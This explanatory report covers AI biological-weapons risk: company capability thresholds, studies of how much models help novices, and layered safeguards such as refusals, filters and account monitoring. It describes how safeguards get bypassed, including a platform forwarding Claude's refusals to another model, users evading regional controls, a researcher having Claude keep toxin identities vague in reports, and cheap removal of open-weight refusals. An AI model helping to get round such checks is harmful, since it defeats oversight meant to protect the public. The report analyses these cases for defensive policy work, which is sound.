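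Companies also compare their models with different baselines. In 2025, Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. A moving baseline can hide a rising danger because, if each new model is only slightly better than the last, none may seem to provide significant uplift over what people already have, even though the total help available grows every year. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but eventually becomes outdated, and a company could then end up restricting help that anyone can get elsewhere.

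Some companies also have thresholds for skilled attackers, but the Forum found full consensus only on thresholds for attackers with little skill. Pannu and colleagues differ mainly in asking what a model can do in biology, regardless of who uses it. A design tool that only experts can operate might not help a novice at all and still be one of the most dangerous models.

The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because no single test is likely to be conclusive. Evaluators should assess whether a model can reason like an expert about biological threats, help with materials, design or release, and carry out research autonomously. The Forum treats crossing a threshold mainly as a reason for more assessment or stronger safeguards, because information may not be enough to overcome the practical obstacles to making a weapon.

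### Current thresholds at three companies

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

| Threshold | Capability | What becomes due | Models at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic CB-1** | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons with catastrophic potential | "ASL-3" protections, including filters on requests and answers, vetted access and security against theft | Claude Mythos Preview, probably |
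| **Anthropic CB-2** | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response | None known |
| **OpenAI High** | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Security during development; safeguards against misuse before release | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
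| **OpenAI Critical** | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None known in biology |
| **Google tracked level** | Help for actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release | Unclear |
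| **Google critical level** | Help for the same actors that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security for the weights | None as of July 2026 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. The entry for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment. Google's entry relies on Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, who told Axios that no model had reached the critical level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Her statement did not cover the lower, tracked level.

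Anthropic and OpenAI separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, and set the second threshold higher. Google's two levels instead differ in the size of the harm. Google added the lower level in April 2026, and it covers attacks that the other two companies might consider too small for these policies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new level but criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

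All three companies have revised their thresholds. Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, a model counted as Critical if it could enable anyone to create a known threat. OpenAI now puts help for novices with known threats under High, so it can release such a model once safeguards are in place. In early 2024 Anthropic had a trigger of a 25% improvement in accuracy on a set of weapons-related questions, compared with using Google alone. It now says it cannot specify far in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, though it concedes that they may differ widely on what makes an argument good.

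Anthropic also reworded CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on models that help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current text requires that a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing an agent to deploying it. This looks more like a higher bar than a clarification, as Anthropic calls it, since a model could greatly speed up an expert team without being able to replace its best scientist.

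OpenAI's thresholds may change next. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels when it launched GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October.

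### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

Companies often apply safeguards before they have shown that a model is over a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that preceded CB-1. OpenAI used the same reasoning in August 2026, when it said GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities might be Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September after more tests, according to its *Path to Astra*.

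It is easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. A low score may mean that the model is weak, but it may also mean that the testers prompted it poorly, that they gave it too few tools, or that it refused to answer. In biology, evaluators also have to use safe proxy experiments to test for the most dangerous capabilities, which adds uncertainty.

Failing to apply needed safeguards can also do far more harm than applying unnecessary ones. Let C be the burden of the safeguards, H the expected harm they would prevent if the model has the capability, and p the probability that it does. The safeguards are worth applying when p × H is greater than C. If H is 10,000 times C, a probability of just over 0.01% is enough. H could be very large for pandemic-level harm, so a company can reasonably act on weak evidence that a model has the capability.

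Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any capable model, and safeguards that block legitimate research make C larger than it appears to an AI company. A company still has to decide how much doubt should trigger safeguards. Google uses "alert thresholds", which it sets below a critical level so that it has time to investigate before a model reaches that level. If the model is found to be far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold.

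### Compute limits and small biological models

Regulators could avoid many of these judgements by using training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model, as the trigger. A developer knows this number roughly before training begins, without running a dangerous test. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ operations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

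Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it works worst for small biological models. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of units of training data. A specialised model with 100 million parameters and a billion units of data would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 limit. It might still be very good at one task if its training data suited that task well. Pannu and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on new data) takes less computing power than building one from scratch.

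Lowering the limit would not help much, because thousands of harmless models would then exceed it. Any fixed number also becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve. The Johns Hopkins centre would keep two triggers, 10²³ operations and the sensitive training data that Cicero and her co-authors singled out, and add a third, the developer's claim that the model has a capability of concern. Developers usually advertise what their models can do, so this trigger is easy to check, although it relies on their honesty. A model that met any of the three conditions would get a closer assessment.

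### An example from vaccine design

Suppose a university team trains a small model to predict how a virus may change, so that vaccine makers can prepare for variants that existing vaccines would not stop. The training takes a few days on ordinary hardware, far below any compute limit.

A reviewer would notice the model from the team's own description, because predicting immune escape is one of the seven categories. The reviewer would then consider the threat scenario. The model would get priority if the virus spreads between people, because someone could try to use the predictions to choose a more dangerous variant. It would matter less if it covers only a virus that cannot spread widely.

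Because this model does not answer in words, an evaluator would test it with a computational task instead of questions. Biologists have measured the effects of many mutations on proteins, and a public benchmark called ProteinGym collects 217 of these datasets. The evaluator could compare the model's predictions with these measurements without making a virus. The Johns Hopkins centre notes that the same score would show both how well the model serves vaccine designers and how useful it might be to an attacker. A separate "danger test" may therefore be unnecessary, but the score cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones.

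The evaluator would compare the result with a threshold set in advance and with what older methods can do. If the model adds little, the team could publish it as usual. If it adds a lot, the team might have to restrict access, or a government might weigh the benefits against the risks. The evaluator should also consider what else an attacker would need, since predicting one trait falls far short of producing a working virus. Pannu and colleagues would judge each capability by the harm it could cause in combination with others.

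A novice could not use this model without help, so the industry's main threshold might not cover it unless evaluators tested it together with an AI agent.

### Toxins, crops and smaller attacks

One objection to focusing safeguards on pandemics is that people can do terrible harm without causing one. A toxin could kill thousands, and smaller attacks may be more likely because they are easier to carry out. A pandemic focus does cover some agricultural harms. A contagious crop disease would count as pandemic-level harm, though contamination of a single harvest would not.

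The objection about toxins applies more strongly to the researchers' order of priorities than to company policy. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's policies all cover chemical as well as biological weapons, and none requires an agent to be contagious at the lower threshold. But in practice, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results to rate chemical capability too, so it could underrate a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

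Small attacks are harder to address because they require more ordinary knowledge. A threshold low enough to cover every model that could help poison a few people would cover most general-purpose models, and strict controls on all of them would burden students, doctors and farmers. Google's tracked level is one compromise, since it requires safeguards proportionate to a smaller harm but not a full safety case. The case for focusing only on pandemic-level harm is strongest for restrictive measures, such as withholding a model or limiting it to vetted users. Companies that already monitor for large attacks have little reason to ignore signs of smaller ones.

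## What tests show about how much AI helps

Companies' thresholds depend on how much a model helps people with biology. Researchers have tried to measure that help with written questions, computer tasks and laboratory work, and the results seem to conflict. The best models now answer virology questions better than virologists do, yet beginners who used AI in a laboratory for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than those who didn't.

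### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models with each other and with people. The common claim that AI beats PhD-level virologists comes from one benchmark, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions cover practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and many include an image. SecureBio chose laboratory methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material.

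In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Newer models do better. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on virology in April 2026, the model scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. It also outscored every expert on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of laboratory work with high-concern human pathogens. Experts often answer only some of the questions, so these rankings are approximate.

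The experts themselves scored only 21.1% on the questions that have no image, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The scoring is part of the explanation. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker must pick out all the true ones to get any credit. Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. All-or-nothing scoring also makes differences in ability look larger. If a question has five statements and each is judged independently, someone who judges about 74% of statements correctly will score 22% (0.74⁵), and someone who judges about 88% correctly will score 53% (0.88⁵). The model is still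 clearly better than the experts, but it does not know more than twice as much virology.

The test leaves out most of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and handling samples. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The questions also come from experts who already know what matters, whereas a beginner would have to work out what to ask.

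The research group Epoch AI found that models had rapidly saturated all the publicly described benchmarks, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Scores had risen too high to show differences between models. Developers also run private evaluations, but they often publish too little about them for outsiders to interpret the results.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual tasks instead of overall scores. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many tasks were uninformative, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk. An average score can therefore hide the progress that evaluators most need to see, because much of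 the score comes from easy questions that every model gets right.

### Beginners with AI at a computer

A model's high score does not prove that a person can use the model well. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, gave biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several language models from mid-2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

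Forty-seven participants with a background in science or engineering were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, usually on one coding task each. The other ten came from fields such as philosophy and English, and answered many written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Much of the evidence on written questions therefore comes from only ten people.

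AI helped beginners on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. On the test about high-concern human pathogens, AI raised beginners' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still scored higher in molecular biology. AI didn't help on a long virology design task for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. They think this meant participants had to read for the answer rather than search for it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

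Zhang and colleagues report that beginners were 4.16 times more accurate overall with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right with AI to the odds without it. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times. That is still a large effect, and the confidence interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

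Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while beginners with AI scored 25.3%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and they may have rejected correct ones because they lacked the knowledge to judge them. If so, beginners could gain more from the same models by trusting them more, which would make the risk larger than the trial suggests.

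The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly limit dangerous use is stronger than this result supports, because at least some of the questions avoided overtly hazardous material. A model that answers those questions may be working as its developer intended.

### Agents and design tools

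AI agents can also run biological software for their users. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven frontier models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool could perform a given function. All of them did worse when they had to work out the function themselves from a description of a realistic design project.

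The researchers then had the agents operate two tools, one that predicts immune escape and one that designs proteins. The agents could do both tasks, but most failed some of the time, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. This is mildly reassuring, since even skilled attackers might find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. Agents built on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, often refused requests or had them blocked by a filter, so their results may understate what the underlying models could do.

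SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on ABC-Bench, a set of agent tasks in biology and programming. On ABLE, which tests whether agents can use biological AI models to design proteins, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

In the most striking design result so far, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used genome models to design 16 working bacteriophages. This shows that a biological AI model can propose the complete genome of a working virus, not only single proteins. But the scientists were specialists, and they could test their designs quickly because these viruses infect bacteria. A virus that spreads between people would be harder to design, because many more traits would have to be right and there is no safe, quick way to test them. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so it provides little evidence of how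 much AI helps. It is better evidence that the most dangerous design capabilities may eventually arrive than that anyone has them now.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical skills comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance were rare, and were either short or limited to about ten participants. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

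The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels.

Participants had five tasks: measuring liquids precisely, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", which simulated the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants only the goal of each task, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without safety classifiers,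 the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The rest of the results lean towards a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. Across the tasks after the first, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. In either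 count, the steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who is ahead at one step is likely to be ahead at the next.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range and an 85.5% probability of being above 1. For completing the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates use more of the data than the main result, but they carry less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after the trial.

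### Why a null result was likely

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI because far fewer participants completed the core sequence than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Experts and professional-level forecasters surveyed separately had expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

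The transcripts and surveys suggest why AI did not help more. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive but struggled to assemble DNA, because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model, although some of the problems were visual.

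Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help beginners. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer that an expert could spot and follow up with a better question. They also suggest that participants did not get all the help the models could give. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since participants who used AI more heavily did no better at keeping cells alive.

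The trial might underestimate the help available to an attacker today. Some of the obstacles were errors by mid-2025 models, and later models may make fewer. Participants also had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. But the trial might overestimate the help, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did each task separately instead of completing a whole project. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a member of the trial team, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the help.

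### The sceptics and the dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers think the danger has been exaggerated from the start. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that existing models posed no immediate biological risk. They also said it would be irresponsible to dismiss future risks.

Their main criticism concerns threat models, the accounts of who might cause harm and how. An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, but most studies had tested only whether language models help people find information and plan. In an early study, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study of 45 people included such a group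 and found no significant difference in plan quality. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study of 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full statistics.

Peppin and colleagues also argue that a lack of information rarely stops people from making biological weapons. Laboratory work depends on tacit skill, and they cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Drawing on the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, they argue that biological AI models also require expertise, money, staff and organisation. Even researchers in the Soviet weapons programme described making a new bacterial strain as complicated. Peppin and colleagues expect progress in biological models to be uneven because the data needed to train them is expensive and often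 proprietary.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that current models make biological weapons a greater threat. They think that better benchmarks could help developers make models safer before release, but that avoiding catastrophe may still require broader measures.

The later trials support the sceptics on one important point. The models in the laboratory trial had excelled at virology questions but did not help beginners much with laboratory work. Their benchmark scores did not predict practical uplift, at least for beginners in 2025.

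The sceptics' evidence about information is outdated. It came from GPT-4 and other models of its generation, and from studies that were unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit with newer models, although they measured it on benchmark questions rather than plans for an attack. Their result makes it hard to defend claims that AI provides nothing people could not easily find online.

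Some tacit skill may be easier to acquire than the sceptics assume, perhaps through videos. Keeping cells alive requires clean technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had therefore expected it to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, proved harder than expected, so some of the remaining difficulty lies in information that better models could supply. Keeping ordinary cells alive is still far from producing a dangerous agent, and the trial did not test the later stages.

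The number of steps in an attack is also weaker evidence against uplift than it appears, because AI help with a single step can multiply the chance of success. Suppose an attempt requires five independent steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, so that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If AI raises the chance at one step to five in ten, the whole attempt becomes five times as likely to succeed, or one in 20,000. Most attempts would still fail, as the sceptics say, but how much the increase matters depends on the number of attempts and the damage from a success.

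### What the trial's interval means for expected harm

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the number of deaths if one does. The inputs below are invented and show only how the calculation works. Assume that ten groups try to start a pandemic in a decade. Without AI, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and a success kills 10 million people. The expected harm without AI is:

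10 × 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 deaths per decade

This is an average over many possible decades. In about 99 out of 100 of them, no attempt would succeed and nobody would die.

Now assume that AI changes the chance of success by the same factor as it changed success at a typical task in the trial.

| Point in the trial's interval | Effect on chance of success | Expected deaths per decade | Change due to AI |
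|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | × 0.74 | 74,000 | 26,000 fewer |
| Middle | × 1.42 | 142,000 | 42,000 more |
| High end | × 2.62 | 262,000 | 162,000 more |

The trial is therefore compatible with AI either slightly reducing the danger or more than doubling it. The middle estimate is a better guess than zero, which is what the last column would show if "no significant difference" meant "no difference". A cautious government would also consider the high end, because an error there would lead to far more deaths.

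This calculation's biggest weakness is its assumption that help with a laboratory task carries over fully to a real attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made participants five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On their view, the high end of the trial's interval would mean less than a doubling, because other barriers would remain.

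The trial also measured only one of the three factors. If AI also encouraged more people to try, raising the number of attempts from ten to 15, expected deaths at the low end of the interval would rise to 111,000, more than without AI. Biological AI models could increase the deaths from each successful attempt, which a trial using a harmless virus cannot detect.

A larger trial could narrow the interval for beginners. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

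n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The two constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With the rates Hong and colleagues planned for, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the number they recruited. To detect a doubling of the actual rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed nearly 350 people per group.

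Such a trial would take months to run, and developers would probably release newer models before it ended. GovAI recommends running one every six months, independently of companies' release schedules. It sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. It also wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert participants, which would be much harder to design. These could test whether AI is most helpful to people who already know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

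## The layers of safeguards and the case for each

AI companies have added safeguards without waiting for trials to show how much their models could help someone cause biological harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the options into five categories: limiting what a model knows, training it to decline harmful requests, detecting misuse, controlling who has access, and helping defenders outside the company. Detection includes filtering single messages and monitoring accounts over time. The taxonomy leaves out measures that protect the model itself, such as security against theft.

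Only two techniques appeared in the safety policies of every Frontier Model Forum member: training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring their inputs and outputs. The Forum doesn't recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how well each one withstands attempts to defeat it.

### Limiting what the model knows

Before training, the developer filters the data by using keyword searches and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to find and discard documents such as detailed accounts of weapons work. A model trained on what remains should be less able to help anyone build a biological weapon, including a person who has stolen the model or defeated its other safeguards. However, much of the same knowledge helps people design vaccines, and a capable model may also infer some of the missing material from harmless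 documents.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training (unlearning), but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse this with modest effort. A more radical proposal is to train a model on plausible but false instructions, so that an attacker's work fails. This could also mislead honest researchers, and nobody can predict how it would affect the model's other answers.

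### Training the model to decline

To teach a model to refuse, a developer trains it on examples of requests paired with suitable answers, some of them refusals. People, or another AI model applying written principles, then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The trained model may answer a request fully, answer it partly or refuse it. Refusals stop people who ask plainly and give up when the model declines.

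Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, as the scores of OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 showed. Users can sometimes word a request so that the model answers anyway, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found that they were about as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She would like tamper-resistant safeguards but doubts whether anyone will manage to build them.

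Biological AI models are harder to train to refuse dangerous requests. Many of them produce sequences or structures instead of sentences, and specialists have not agreed on which outputs count as dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, refusal training for these models existed only in theory in July 2025.

### Filtering requests and answers

A filter, which is separate from the main model, checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates the probability that the text contains harmful material. It blocks the exchange if that probability is above a threshold the company sets. The company can improve the filter without retraining the main model, and the filter can still block a harmful exchange if the main model fails to refuse.

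Filters take computing power and can delay answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the cost of the company's bioweapons classifiers at around 5% of the cost of running its models. A filter that judges each exchange separately can miss a harmful project if its parts look harmless. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more of these projects but also blocks more legitimate science.

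The Frontier Model Forum notes that blocking can also make misuse less visible, because an open refusal may prompt a malicious user to try other methods. One experimental alternative is to slow the model down or give poorer answers without telling the user. That might waste an attacker's time, but a wrongly suspected scientist could act on a bad answer without knowing it was bad.

### Checking users and monitoring accounts

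Access controls use information about the person instead of the text. A company decides which models and features to offer based on a user's identity, institution or location. It may give access to a few research partners first, block countries under sanctions, or limit an AI agent's use of biological design tools. These controls mainly stop anonymous users and people with no plausible reason for access. They are weaker against someone with a stolen identity or a disguised location. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a distinct problem because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring.

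Account monitoring looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated attempts to get blocked information. Staff may investigate an alert and can then warn the user, close the account or inform the authorities. Monitoring can catch a project that no single message would reveal. But it intrudes on privacy, ordinary research can look suspicious, and one company sees only what happens on its own service.

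Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This total covers breaches of all its policies, not only those on biology. Users made 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, just over a tenth of the number appealed. Some bans were therefore mistakes, but the error rate can't be calculated from these figures because most banned users never appealed.

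### Protecting the weights

Filters, access controls and account monitoring work only while the company runs the model. A thief who copied the weights would in effect have an open model, with none of these safeguards and only the limits that training had built in. Guerra's results suggest that the model's refusals would not last long.

Weight security controls which employees, machines and programs can access a model's weights, and tries to detect anyone copying them. It mostly guards against insiders and well-resourced groups or states, because an ordinary user has neither the means to steal a frontier model nor the hardware to run it. Anthropic and OpenAI both require such security at their capability thresholds. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for mandating weight-security standards, which leaves companies largely free to decide how much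 security is enough.

### Helping defenders outside the company

The remaining safeguards are beyond the model's control. An AI company can tell DNA sellers or governments about a new kind of misuse, or help build better screening tools. Other defences in the taxonomy include customer checks by sellers of specialised equipment, vetting of laboratory staff, oversight of automated laboratories and export controls. These defences can stop an attacker who used a different company's model or no AI at all, if the sellers and laboratories take part.

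The Frontier Model Forum expects these outside defences to matter more as training becomes cheaper. Other developers may eventually build equally capable models with no safeguards, and one company's careful filters would then provide little protection.

Combining safeguards gives more protection when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten and their failures are independent, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they all miss the same requests, three layers are no better than one. Refusals and filters are likely to share some failures because both depend on the wording of the exchange. A check on a customer's identity or a DNA order uses different evidence, so it may add more protection than a second filter.

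### One request through the layers

A user who claims to be a university virologist might ask a frontier model for help planning a study of how a virus escapes immunity, and say the aim is a better vaccine. The user could be telling the truth or imitating how a real researcher would phrase the request.

Filtering the training data would make little difference, since most of the project draws on mainstream immunology. The model might explain the published background and decline to give experimental details. A filter on the exchange might block it because immune escape is a capability of concern, or allow it because the purpose is medical. A careful liar could write the same request as an honest scientist, so neither the model nor the filter could tell them apart.

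Information about the user helps more. A confirmed post at a university and an approved project could justify a full answer, while an unverified user might get only a weaker model. Account monitoring might show that the user has hidden their location or that strangers share the account. Staff could then look into the institution. A hidden location can still have an innocent explanation, for example if a scientist lives where the company doesn't offer its service and wants the best tool available. If the project reached a laboratory, a DNA seller might see an order and a delivery address that the AI company never saw.

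### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five groups of users whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. All five got around controls meant to keep out users in regions the company doesn't serve. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The users are working scientists, and the company does not claim that they meant harm.

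In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved gain-of-function research on a virus spread by mosquitoes. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a request, the platform's operator sent it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research output.

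Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on avian influenza and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

The filters did not stop the other three projects:

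- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The research concerned how a family of viruses disables immunity, and its stated aim was to weaken them.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that could paralyse.
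- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

By design, the filter did little to impede the two toxin projects, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably detect intent in advanced dual-use work, and that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

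The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good. In the toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location. It could not establish that the users planned to harm anyone. A scientist doing the same work from a supported country might not have broken any rule. The cases offer less support for trusted access as the answer, since researchers at a credible state institution might pass many ordinary identity checks. The cases also come from the company's own investigators, and outsiders cannot check them while the details remain secret.

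The five cases also don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them from its most notable findings. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), the company also examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It called most of them "ordinary civilian science", though some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips, reporting for CNN, described the 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, which sounds more alarming than Anthropic's own wording.

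The cases show that restrictions can push users elsewhere without stopping them. The influenza researcher ended up with a weaker model, which presumably gave less help. The platform's customers could get answers from another company, so blocking them at Anthropic achieved less.

### RAND's nine mitigations

RAND published a strategy for this problem in August 2026. Guerra and her colleagues chose nine mitigations based on their analysis of each step in an attack.

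| Purpose | Mitigations | Actors most affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict information and AI tools** | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
| **Restrict materials** | One: wider screening of products and customers for biological precursors | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
| **Detect misuse** | Two: real-time monitoring of model use, and sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments | Determined actors who get round restrictions |
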